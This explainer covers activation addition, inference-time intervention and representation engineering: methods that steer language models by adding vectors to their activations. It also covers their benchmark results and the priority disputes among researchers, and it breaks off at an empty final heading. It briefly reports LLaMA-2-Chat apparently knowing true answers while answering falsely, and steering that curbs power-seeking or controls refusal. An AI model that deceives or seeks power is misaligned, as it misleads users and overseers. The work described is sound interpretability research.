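# Team Shard's activation addition, representation engineering and later research on steering language models

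## What did Team Shard's activation addition do?

Activation addition changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the user's prompt. The user picks two short prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the numbers the model computes for each. The user then subtracts one set from the other and adds the difference to the numbers the model computes while processing some other text. A small research group called Team Shard published the method in May 2023, with demonstrations on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Two related methods, inference-time intervention and representation engineering, appeared later the same year.

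The group took its name from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out in 2022. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the theory holds that human values are influences on decision-making, or "shards", formed by past rewards and activated in particular contexts. In *Team Shard Status Report* (August 2022), the members called themselves a "nebulous alignment research collective". Formally, they belonged to John Wentworth's part of SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Turner later mentored his own stream there, and Alex Cloud then joined him as co-mentor, according to a recent call for applicants, *Team Shard*. The stream's official description, MATS's *Team Shard*, lists steering vectors among the findings that shard theory helped make possible.

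### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The model computes new activations for each input, while its weights are set during training and stay the same.

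In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Part of each layer, called attention, also carries information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

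GPT-2-XL's residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per position. These numbers can be treated as a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and the difference between two points is a vector, which has a direction and a length. Many researchers suspect that models represent features such as topic or sentiment as directions in this space. If so, moving a point along the "wedding" direction should make the text more about weddings. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can show that information about weddings is present but not that the model uses it. Adding a vector to the activations and checking whether the output changes is a more direct test.

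### The cheese vector

Team Shard first tried this on a maze-solving network rather than a language model. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which had 3.5 million parameters, to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

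In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this network twice on the same maze, with and without the cheese, with the mouse on its starting square both times. They recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through the network and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector. They then subtracted this same vector from the activations wherever the mouse stood in the maze. At the fork where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes.

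Adding the vector did almost nothing, which would be odd if the vector represented a general desire for cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was in about the same place. Peli Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the network's field of view. If so, a stronger signal would make no difference to a network that already detects the cheese. In many mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese. These results fit a change in perception at least as well as the change in goals that the team described. Turner also built a "top-right vector", which drew the mouse to the top-right corner when he added it, and he could combine it with the cheese vector.

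Turner saw early on that the technique might also work on language models. In his "algebraic value-editing conjecture", he proposed that additions this simple could deeply change properties that matter for alignment (whether an AI system pursues what its designers intend) without retraining. Shard theory gave him a reason to expect this. If a network has several goals and the situation determines which one is active, then the active goal can change from moment to moment, and a network holds that kind of temporary information in its activations.

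In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he gave a 60% probability to a narrower claim, that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values with no further training. On 4 March he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed in the maze. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing additional results and related work he had since learned about. In 2024 he judged the conjecture true and called it his most successful prediction.

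This was a good forecast that the technique would transfer, made on very little evidence. The conjecture itself is harder to judge because nobody had defined a "deep" change in advance, and Turner had written at the time that working "well or deeply or reliably is another question entirely". He also dropped the phrase "value editing", agreeing with a reader who found it pretentious given that nobody knows what a model's values are.

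### The algorithm

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023; final version October 2024) presents the method as a short algorithm. The user supplies a contrast pair, a layer *l*, an injection coefficient *c* and a starting position *a*, then follows these steps.

1. Pad the shorter prompt of the pair with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
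2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at the input to layer *l*. Call the recording for the wanted property h₊ and the one for its opposite h₋.
3. Subtract to get h₊ − h₋. This is the steering vector, and it contains one list of numbers for each token position in the padded pair.
4. Multiply it by *c*.
5. Run the model on the user's own prompt as far as layer *l*, and add the scaled vector to the residual stream from position *a* onwards. In their main experiments the authors fixed *a* at 1, which puts the addition on the first few tokens.
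6. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate the text.

The method therefore replaces a state h with h + c(h₊ − h₋) at the positions it modifies. As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the model computed (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector is then (2, −1). With c = 2, a state of (0, 1) in the user's prompt becomes (0, 1) + (4, −2) = (4, −1), which the later layers then process.

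The procedure requires no training, so any machine that can run the model can also steer it if the user has access to the activations. The team found many of its contrast pairs within minutes.

At a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to, so it made up roughly nine-tenths of the input to the next layers at those positions. The text still stayed coherent, probably because the vector was added near the start of the prompt, so the last position, which produces the next token, could recover. When Team Shard moved a wedding vector to the end of the prompt, the average number of wedding words per completion rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but the grammar broke down.

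### Weddings, toxicity and sentiment

The best-known demonstration uses the prompt "I hate you because". Unsteered, GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team disclosed that it had picked this pair from thirty samples and most of its other examples from three, so the examples show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

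In the wedding experiments, the team took the difference between GPT-2-XL's activations for "weddings" and for a blank space, added it at each layer in turn, and counted the completions that contained any of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Steering worked best at the sixth layer, where more than 90% of completions contained at least one of the words, compared with about 2% without steering.

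To check whether the vector damaged the model, Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Adding the vector at layer 16 reduced perplexity to 0.875 times its normal value on wedding-related sentences and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994 times, on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so the vector's effect differed from that of adding the word. The team pointed out that this is not a sensible way to prompt a model, so the test did not compare the vector with good prompting. The vector also had a negligible effect on the model's answers in a test of general knowledge.

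The 90% figure and the finding of no side effects come from different settings. Steering was strongest at layer 6, while the finding of no side effects comes from layer 16. In the team's earlier tests, adding the vector before layer 9 noticeably worsened predictions on text about the shipping industry.

The later version of the paper examined toxicity in OPT and LLaMA-3, two open models from Meta. Each model continued 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from a standard collection, with and without the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The continuations were scored automatically for toxicity, disfluency (perplexity under a separate OpenAI model) and relevance (similarity to the prompt).

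| Model | Steering | Toxicity (lower is better) | Disfluency (lower is better) | Relevance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | none | .134 | 8.9 | .369 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | ActAdd | .112 | 13.8 | .329 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | none | .114 | 6.3 | .391 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | ActAdd | .108 | 6.7 | .365 |

Activation addition reduced OPT's toxicity by about a sixth but increased its disfluency by more than half. On LLaMA-3, it reduced toxicity by only about 5%, with a small increase in disfluency. Switching from OPT to an unsteered LLaMA-3 reduced toxicity nearly as much as steering OPT did, and also produced more fluent text.

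Team Shard claimed the best results to date on toxicity, and steered OPT did score lower on toxicity than the six rival methods and baselines in their comparison. But they took many of the rival figures from earlier papers, which had let models sample from all possible next tokens. Team Shard sampled only from the most probable ones, which tends to make text more fluent. An older model had also scored the fluency of one rival. The fluency gaps between methods (13.8 for ActAdd, above 50 for some others) are therefore hard to interpret. The comparison of each model with its unsteered version is more reliable.

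Activation addition had a larger effect on sentiment. When LLaMA-3 was asked to continue negative film reviews, it produced positive text 67% of the time with steering and 42% without, while disfluency rose from 6.1 to 15.2. Steering raised OPT's rate from 45% to 56%. A rival method, PREADD, reached 62% on OPT, though with a much worse fluency score, so the claim to a record for turning negative text positive rests on the LLaMA-3 result. These results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that were small even then.

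### The failures the team published

Team Shard reported that GPT-2-XL still produced insults when "Love" was added without subtracting "Hate", and concluded that an added prompt needs to be paired with a subtracted one. One reader of the original post doubted this and ran a blind trial as the sole judge. The reader found the output of "Love" alone more loving 15 times and that of the paired version 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the advice came from early tests, probably on other prompts, and that he had no experiment at hand to cite. The reader's trial was small and used a coefficient of 5, while the published failures had used 3 and 10. Even so, there is little evidence that subtracting "Hate" helps, at least for this pair.

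Team Shard searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French. Adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced text about whether an "appelle" is a mare or a donkey. A reader later combined dozens of additions to get GPT-2-small to drift into something that looked like French. The result made little sense, but neither did the model's French without steering. Conditional instructions also failed. A vector meant to make the model shout a set phrase after the word "goose" only garbled the text.

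It was hard to predict how large a coefficient the model could take before its output broke down. A coefficient of 100 wrecked the output for a vector built from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, yet "Anger" minus "Calm" at 2,000 left the text readable. The text stayed readable at 2,000 partly because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each computation. Past a certain size, a bigger vector only drowns out the other information at that position, and later positions may not depend on what was lost. This doesn't explain why 100 wrecked the output for the wedding vector, and the team said it didn't know why. A reader suggested that the two wedding sentences mean nearly the same thing, since people rarely announce that they don't constantly talk about weddings, and that the difference between them would therefore be unnatural.

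Small changes in wording also mattered. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, and the team ruled out a difference in the vectors' size as the reason. Turner and colleagues printed five examples from Llama-1-13B, an early Meta model, and reported that three, including the anger vector, failed to replicate. They had kept the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, so retuning might have made some of them work. Either way, users couldn't assume that a vector recipe that worked on one model would work on another.

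### From forum post to preprint

The work first appeared as a post on the AI Alignment Forum in May 2023. In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recast it as a preprint, *Activation Addition*, for which Gavin Leech formalised the algorithm and wrote most of the new text. A forum summary, *ActAdd*, introduced the abbreviation. In October 2024 the authors retitled and expanded the paper, and Juan Vazquez, who had run the toxicity and sentiment experiments, joined them. In notes on *Activation Addition*, Leech calls this the ICLR 2025 version, after a leading machine-learning conference, but still lists the work as a preprint and links to the conference's submission site without mentioning acceptance. The paper seems never to have been formally published. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), including Turner, did publish its successor, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering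 Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

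## How do inference-time intervention and representation engineering differ from it?

Activation addition takes its steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Inference-time intervention (ITI) and representation engineering (RepE), which appeared in June and October 2023, usually take theirs from many examples. ITI was designed for one purpose, making answers truthful, and changes only a few dozen small components of the model. RepE covers both detecting and controlling concepts such as honesty in a model's activations, and one of its methods retrains part of the model.

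### Inference-time intervention

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, and the layer combines these vectors. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of only 48 of the 1,024 heads in Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

They chose the heads using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come with sample answers labelled true or false. The method has five steps.

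1. Run the model on each question joined to one of its sample answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head's outputs to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Rank the heads by how well their probes do on answers kept out of training, and keep the best *K*.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction that leads from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. Measure how widely the outputs spread along it.
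5. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head along its direction, and do so again for every new token.

The method replaces a head's output x with x + ασθ, where θ is the direction, scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. If a head had θ = (1, 0) and σ = 0.2, an α of 15 would add 15 × 0.2 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). "Inference-Time Intervention" used an α of 15, which shifts each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

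The best probes distinguished true answers from false ones about 83% of the time, while LLaMA's own answers scored only about 30%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score measures whether answers are informative as well as truthful, because a model that replied "I have no comment" to everything would never state a falsehood. A larger α made the model more truthful but less helpful.

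Li and colleagues also compared ITI with other methods that could use the same 5% of the TruthfulQA data, about 300 question-answer pairs. ITI did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than few-shot prompting, which places example answers in the prompt. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting worked reasonably well.

Inference-Time Intervention also reports that shifting each head along its probe's direction worked much less well than using the difference between the averages for true and false answers. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each state consists of two numbers. The first is higher for true answers than for false ones, and random noise raises or lowers both numbers together. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is roughly (1, −1). Moving a state in that direction lowers the second number, even though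 its average is the same for true and false answers. The difference between the averages is (1, 0), so moving along it changes only the first number.

### What many pairs add

Averaging also removes quirks of particular words. In the earlier toy example, "Love" minus "Hate" gave (2, −1). Suppose two more pairs of loving and hateful words give (1, 0) and (3, 1). The three differences average to (2, 0). The first number was positive for every pair, so it remains in the average. The second was negative for one pair and positive for another, so it probably reflected the particular words, and it cancels out. ActAdd uses a single pair, so it cannot separate the effect of the particular words from the difference between love and hate.

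RepE uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied directly to the three differences, PCA gives a direction within 5 degrees of (2, 0), so the choice of method hardly matters here. But standard PCA first centres the points by subtracting their average, (2, 0), which is the direction the user wants. This leaves (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), whose main direction is (1, 1), 45 degrees away from (2, 0).

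RepE avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference, or by pairing examples at random. The shared shift then points forwards in some pairs and backwards in others, so it becomes the main source of variation. Reversing the second of the three toy differences brings standard PCA back to within about 8 degrees of (2, 0). In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad reported the same problem in an open-source steering library. When the positive prompt was held fixed and only the negative one varied, the resulting vector had almost nothing to do with the concept.

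### Reading a concept

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, presented RepE as a "top-down" way to make AI systems more transparent. Much interpretability research tries to explain a network from the bottom up, through individual neurons and their connections. Zou and colleagues instead studied patterns across whole layers, much as a psychologist can study emotions without tracing every nerve cell.

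Their reading procedure, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps.

1. Choose texts that vary in the concept and put each into a template that asks about it, such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following". For a behaviour such as honesty, instruct the model to act honestly in one version and dishonestly in the other.
2. Record the activations, by default at the last token of the template. For a behaviour, record them at each token of the response.
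3. Pair the recordings, subtract one from the other in each pair and take the first principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector.

To score a new text, the user takes the dot product of its activations with the reading vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to find the vector. "Representation Engineering" calls the procedure unsupervised because this step requires no labels, but it uses a few labelled examples to decide which end of the vector means "true" and which layer to read.

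On TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice task, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat scored 29.9% when Zou and colleagues used the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, and up to 69.8% when they used the answer with the highest truthfulness reading from its activations. They concluded that the model often knew the right answer and was being dishonest. But asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness gave 59.2%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from changing the question. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model support the reading method better, because asking for a rating raised the score only from 31.0% to 32.2%, while reading the activations raised it to between 55% and 59%.

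### Controlling it

For control, RepE offers three "controllers", which supply the change, and three operators, which apply it.

The simplest controller is the reading vector, which is the same for every input. The authors saw this as a weakness. To get the contrast vector, the model processes the user's text with two opposing instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference in activations becomes the vector. This is close to ActAdd, except that both prompts include the user's text, so the vector has to be computed again for each input. The authors change several layers, starting with the earliest, and recompute the difference at each one to account for the changes already made.

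Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) makes the change permanent. It attaches small trainable matrices to the model's attention weights and leaves the original weights frozen. The matrices are trained until the modified model produces the original model's activations plus a multiple of the contrast vector, without the vector being added. For honesty, this took 40 to 80 training steps. *Representation Engineering* also applies LoRRA to reduce immoral and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games. The smaller of two models then scored 93.5 for immorality, down from 100.2, and earned almost the same reward in the games.

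The operators are simple arithmetic. Take the vector v = (2, 0) from the toy example.

- **Addition** replaces a state R with R + v, or with R − v to suppress the concept. The state (3, 1) becomes (5, 1) or (1, 1).
- **Piecewise addition** pushes a state further in whichever direction it already leans, so (3, 1) becomes (5, 1) but (−3, 1) becomes (−5, 1). The formula is R + sign(R·v)v.
- **Projection** removes the part of the state that lies along v, so (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The formula is R − (R·v / ‖v‖²)v.

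ActAdd and ITI only add. The table sets out the other differences.

| | ActAdd | ITI | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two prompts | A few hundred labelled answers | Usually 5 to 128 pairs for a reading vector; two instructions for a contrast vector |
| Where it acts | Residual stream at one layer | Outputs of selected attention heads | Layer activations, often at several layers; LoRRA changes attention weights |
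| Which tokens | The first few of the prompt, in the main experiments | Every token | Varies; LoRRA trains on the response |
| Training | None | Probes only | None for the vectors; LoRRA fine-tunes added matrices |
| Goal | Steering topic, sentiment and other properties | Truthful answers | Understanding and controlling many safety-related concepts |
| Reads the model? | No | Only to choose heads | Yes, as a main aim |

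Later summaries often blur these differences. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning models through their activations, describes ActAdd and RepE in one notation, as functions applied to chosen positions at a chosen layer. This shows what they share, but unlike the original, its version of ActAdd adds one vector at every position and uses a principal component of many pairs as the contrast vector.

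### The TruthfulQA comparison

Zou and colleagues tested their methods against ActAdd on the same multiple-choice task. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd (modified) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

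The reading vector is RepE's closest counterpart to ActAdd, since both add a fixed vector. It scored only 0.4 points higher than ActAdd on the smaller model and 3.6 points higher on the larger one. The contrast vector brought a much larger improvement, scoring 17 to 18 points above no steering, whereas simply telling the model to be truthful had not raised its score.

The contrast vector needs more than three times the computation of an ordinary run, because the model must also process the input with each of the two instructions. It also changed every third layer through most of the network, while ActAdd as published changes one, so the table can't separate the benefit of fitting the vector to the input from the benefit of acting on more layers. LoRRA kept about two-thirds of the improvement with almost no extra computation at inference, but it requires some training.

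The test also used a modified version of Team Shard's ActAdd. Zou and colleagues took the difference only at the last token of each prompt and reported that this did better than the original, so the change probably helped ActAdd. The comparison leaves out ITI, and ITI's 65.1% on Alpaca isn't comparable because it comes from a different model and is based on answers that model wrote itself.

### Did representation engineering improve on linear probes?

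Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the paper had shown much of an advance. In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to the blogger's enthusiastic account, he argued that the natural baseline for LAT was a linear probe, a standard tool long before 2023. In the paper's one experiment comparing the two, the probe read the concept just as well. For control, the natural baseline was fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and he saw no such comparison in the paper.

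He also saw little advantage in LAT's lack of labels, because it works without them only if the texts vary mainly in the concept of interest, and building such a collection takes about as much effort as labelling one. He questioned whether an honesty vector detects that the model is about to lie, since it might instead respond to lies earlier in the text. Adding the vector could then work somewhat like a prompt full of lies, which makes further lies more likely.

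Greenblatt still credited the paper with giving a clear framework for detecting worrying behaviour with simple classifiers, and with combining reading and control, using each to check the other. He also thought it had shown that labels can be unnecessary in more cases than earlier work had. He thought the method might need less data than other methods, but wasn't sure how much that mattered.

The experiment he pointed to does address control. Zou and colleagues computed five directions for "utility", roughly how pleasant a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. They tested how well each direction classified situations, whether adding it changed the tone of the model's writing, and whether removing it made the model worse at judging situations. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, classified best but had little or no effect on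 the writing. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be useless for steering. Li and colleagues had also seen this with their attention heads.

But this gives little support to RepE's own procedure. The direction that did best across the three tests was the difference between the averages for pleasant and unpleasant situations, which requires labels and is closer to ITI than to LAT. PCA also did well. A plain "Love" minus "Hate" difference, familiar from Team Shard's work, classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. Greenblatt's objection therefore holds for reading. For control, the paper gave good reason to look beyond probes but less reason to prefer PCA to a simple difference between averages.

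A later comparison also favours averaging. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested several ways of computing a direction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using the same layer and data for each. On multiple-choice questions, the average difference worked best for all seven behaviours tested, which included refusing requests and seeking wealth. For refusal, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 87.5%, compared with 79.2% for a classifier's direction and 64.5% for a principal component. In free-form answers, the average difference worked best for four behaviours and the classifier's direction for three.

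Im and Li label the classifier "ITI" and the principal component "RepE", but both differ from the published methods. The ITI paper had already favoured averages over the classifier's direction, and its method shifted attention heads, whereas Im and Li changed the residual stream. For RepE, Im and Li kept the same sign on every difference, so centring removed the shift that the differences shared. Their result is good evidence for averaging but weak evidence against RepE as published.

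Im and Li also proved that the average difference is the single vector that brings negative examples closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. This follows from a basic property of averages and doesn't guarantee good behaviour on inputs that need no correction. On refusal questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the average difference cut that answer's probability by 34 percentage points.

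## Who came first, and what did later research take from Team Shard?

Researchers had steered neural networks with added vectors for years before Team Shard did, as the team acknowledged. Team Shard claimed only to be the first to steer a language model this way without using optimisation to find the vector. In May 2023, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, both established machine-learning researchers, questioned how significant that difference was.

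### Vector arithmetic before 2023

Arithmetic on a network's internal numbers is about a decade older than activation addition. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that the vectors a network learns for words can capture analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". By 2016, Anders Larsen and colleagues, and separately Tom White, had applied the same kind of arithmetic to image generators. They subtracted the average internal vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones and added the result to the vectors for other faces. Adding a larger multiple produced a broader smile.

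In the Plug and Play Language Model (2020), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues altered a language model's activations as it generated text. They used a separate classifier to score the text for a property such as positive sentiment, then shifted the activations slightly along the gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest. Li and colleagues trace the idea behind ITI to this family of methods, which need repeated forward and backward passes through the model.

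The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They wanted a vector that would make GPT-2 produce a particular sentence when they added it to the activations. With the model's weights frozen, they searched by gradient descent for the vector z that maximised

Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z),

which is the log probability of the whole sentence, added up token by token. The vectors reproduced their target sentences almost perfectly, and the authors could also use them to change a text's style. But each new sentence required a new search.

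In December 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published task arithmetic, which applies the same idea to a model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to the original weights strengthens the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. For example, subtracting a vector for toxic text makes a model less toxic. In early 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues worked with activations instead. They trained a method that encodes facts as vectors and used the vectors to edit what a model treated as true.

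### The forum dispute

In a May 2023 post, Team Shard acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. The team claimed to be the first to do so "without using machine optimization", and listed faster experiments as one benefit of this. The post opened with a broader claim of "a new scalable way of interacting with language models". Thomas Kwa, a reader, called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment that Kwa had seen.

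Hendrycks, who became the senior author of the RepE paper five months later, asked for a more thorough account of related work. He was writing as Dan H, in comments collected as *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. He asked partly because he had mistaken an odd break in the middle of the post's literature review for its end, and so thought the review covered only two works. Daniel Filan, another reader, spotted the mistake, and Hendrycks acknowledged it. Turner counted 14 papers in the review, some of them in footnotes, and reorganised it to make them easier to find. Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum, argued that the review was about as detailed as those in papers Hendrycks had co-written.

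Hendrycks also had a more specific complaint that did not depend on the misreading. The post covered task arithmetic in one sentence of a footnote, but he thought the method was similar enough to activation addition to need a proper conceptual comparison or, preferably, experiments. He also wondered whether alignment researchers were missing relevant progress when it appeared outside their own forum.

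Turner replied that the methods were very different, because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and changes the weights, while activation addition does neither. He added that his post on the maze network had already described task arithmetic as a "dual" of his technique. Another reader pointed out that activation addition needs far less data and computation. Hendrycks asked whether this efficiency came with worse performance, and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a direct comparison, for instance on toxicity, would be sensible.

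In the paper's final version, Turner and colleagues met the request for discussion by placing task arithmetic in a table of earlier methods. They did not include the requested experiment, and their toxicity test has no task vectors. They explained that they had left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare lighter-weight methods. Nobody in the exchange could therefore say whether adding activations worked better or worse than adding weights.

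Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, first wrote that he was assuming the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, though he couldn't tell. He also thought the forum was driving experts away by quibbling with Hendrycks instead of answering him. After Turner replied, Steinhardt wrote a longer comment. He called the post more thorough than nearly everything else on the forum and said Hendrycks had focused too much on task arithmetic. He thought the closest precedents were in computer vision.

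He saw the field as variations on one idea. A researcher can learn a direction or compute it by averaging, can change activations or weights, and can work with text or images. He thought that what works in one case usually works in the other. In his view, Team Shard had therefore "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about, and describing this as a new way of interacting with models could mislead readers. One of the post's authors thanked him and expected the comment to improve the upcoming paper.

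Neither Hendrycks nor Steinhardt named an earlier study that had steered a language model by adding vectors found without optimisation, so they did not refute Team Shard's narrow claim to have done this first. Steinhardt objected that such a narrow claim contains little that is new. The strength of his objection depends partly on a mathematical point he made in passing.

### Is averaging the same as learning?

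Steinhardt wrote that simple averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". This is exactly true in one common case. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

A linear probe with weights w assigns an activation x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of being a positive example, such as a loving text rather than a hateful one. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples and training starts with all weights at zero.

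1. With zero weights, w·x is zero, so the probe gives every example a probability of ½.
2. Under logistic loss, the usual measure of error for such a probe, each example pulls the weights by (y − ½)x, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A positive example therefore contributes +½x and a negative one −½x.
3. Gradient descent averages these contributions. Half the examples are positive, with average μ₊, and half are negative, with average μ₋. The result is ½(½μ₊) − ½(½μ₋) = ¼(μ₊ − μ₋).
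4. With a step size of η, the new weights are w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋).

So after one step, the probe's weights point exactly along the difference between the two averages. In the earlier toy example, the activations were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". With η = 4, the first step gives weights of (2, −1), the same as the activation addition vector.

The result depends on having equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If 90% were positive, the first step would be (η/2)(0.9μ₊ − 0.1μ₋), which could point mostly along the average positive activation instead of along the difference between the two averages.

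It also holds only for the first step. As training continues, examples that the probe already classifies well count for less, and the weights shift towards whatever best separates the rest. The two directions that Li and colleagues compared for ITI are therefore roughly the start and end of one training run. The choice between learning and averaging can matter in practice. Steering along the difference between averages raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the trained probe's direction raised it to only 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%.

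Activation addition is mathematically close to the Plug and Play approach. If a linear classifier takes as input the activations that the user wants to change, the gradient of its score points along its weights. After a single training step, those weights would point along the difference between the two classes' average activations, so the classifier would push the activations in that direction. Activation addition therefore resembles Plug and Play with about the simplest classifier possible.

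The link to Subramani and colleagues is much weaker. Their search did not contrast two sets of examples. Its first step would depend on how the model's output responds to a small change in its activations, and would generally point in a different direction from the difference between two prompts' activations.

Steinhardt was therefore right that the formula was close to existing ones. The result could still be new, because nobody could tell from the formula alone that a single pair of words would be enough to steer a language model and leave its text readable. Turner himself had been unsure that it would work. Team Shard's contribution was mainly empirical. It showed that a known idea worked on a language model, at least some of the time, even with so little data.

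### How the papers credit one another

The three 2023 methods appeared close together, and their authors broadly agree on the order. Li and colleagues, in the June 2024 version of their ITI paper, cite Team Shard's forum post as earlier work with "hand-selected" steering vectors, alongside the trained vectors of Subramani and colleagues. Turner and colleagues say that ITI was developed independently, and Turner later described the two methods as concurrent. The forum post came out in May and the ITI paper in June, so there was little time for either to influence the other.

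Whether ITI or Team Shard came first depends on what counts as publication. During the forum dispute, Hendrycks said that researchers usually go by the date a full-length paper first appears as a preprint. By that standard, ITI came first, because Team Shard's preprint followed in August. If a detailed forum post counts, Team Shard was first by a few weeks.

RepE came later by either standard. Zou and colleagues describe activation addition as the "culmination of a series of blog posts". They fairly present their own programme as broader, because it also covers reading concepts and tuning a model's representations. Turner and colleagues note that RepE "followed our work" and distinguish the two by the models and tasks in their experiments. That distinction is weaker, because using a different model or task doesn't change the method.

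In April 2024, the RepE team asked for credit after Andy Arditi and colleagues posted work on the same forum showing that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses requests. Hendrycks posted a message from Andy Zou, RepE's first author, saying that the RepE paper had already shown exactly this. Arditi took the message as an accusation of duplicating earlier work and disputed it. He also noted that the sentence asking for a citation had been added later in an unmarked edit. Still, he called the request for a citation highly reasonable, accepted that his team was at fault for omitting it, and added a section on related work. Another researcher, who had published an earlier post on steering refusal, thought the new work went beyond both that post and RepE.

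Turner made a similar complaint later in 2024, just after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that turned almost every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. He wrote that people working on activation engineering were giving too little credit to the maze and GPT-2 papers, and asked them to cite both where appropriate.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal paper, has since given some support to this complaint. He often meets people who wrongly think the refusal paper introduced steering vectors. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests credit has moved towards a later, better-known paper. The mistake also deprives Subramani and colleagues of credit, who had named the technique two years earlier.

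### What later work inherited

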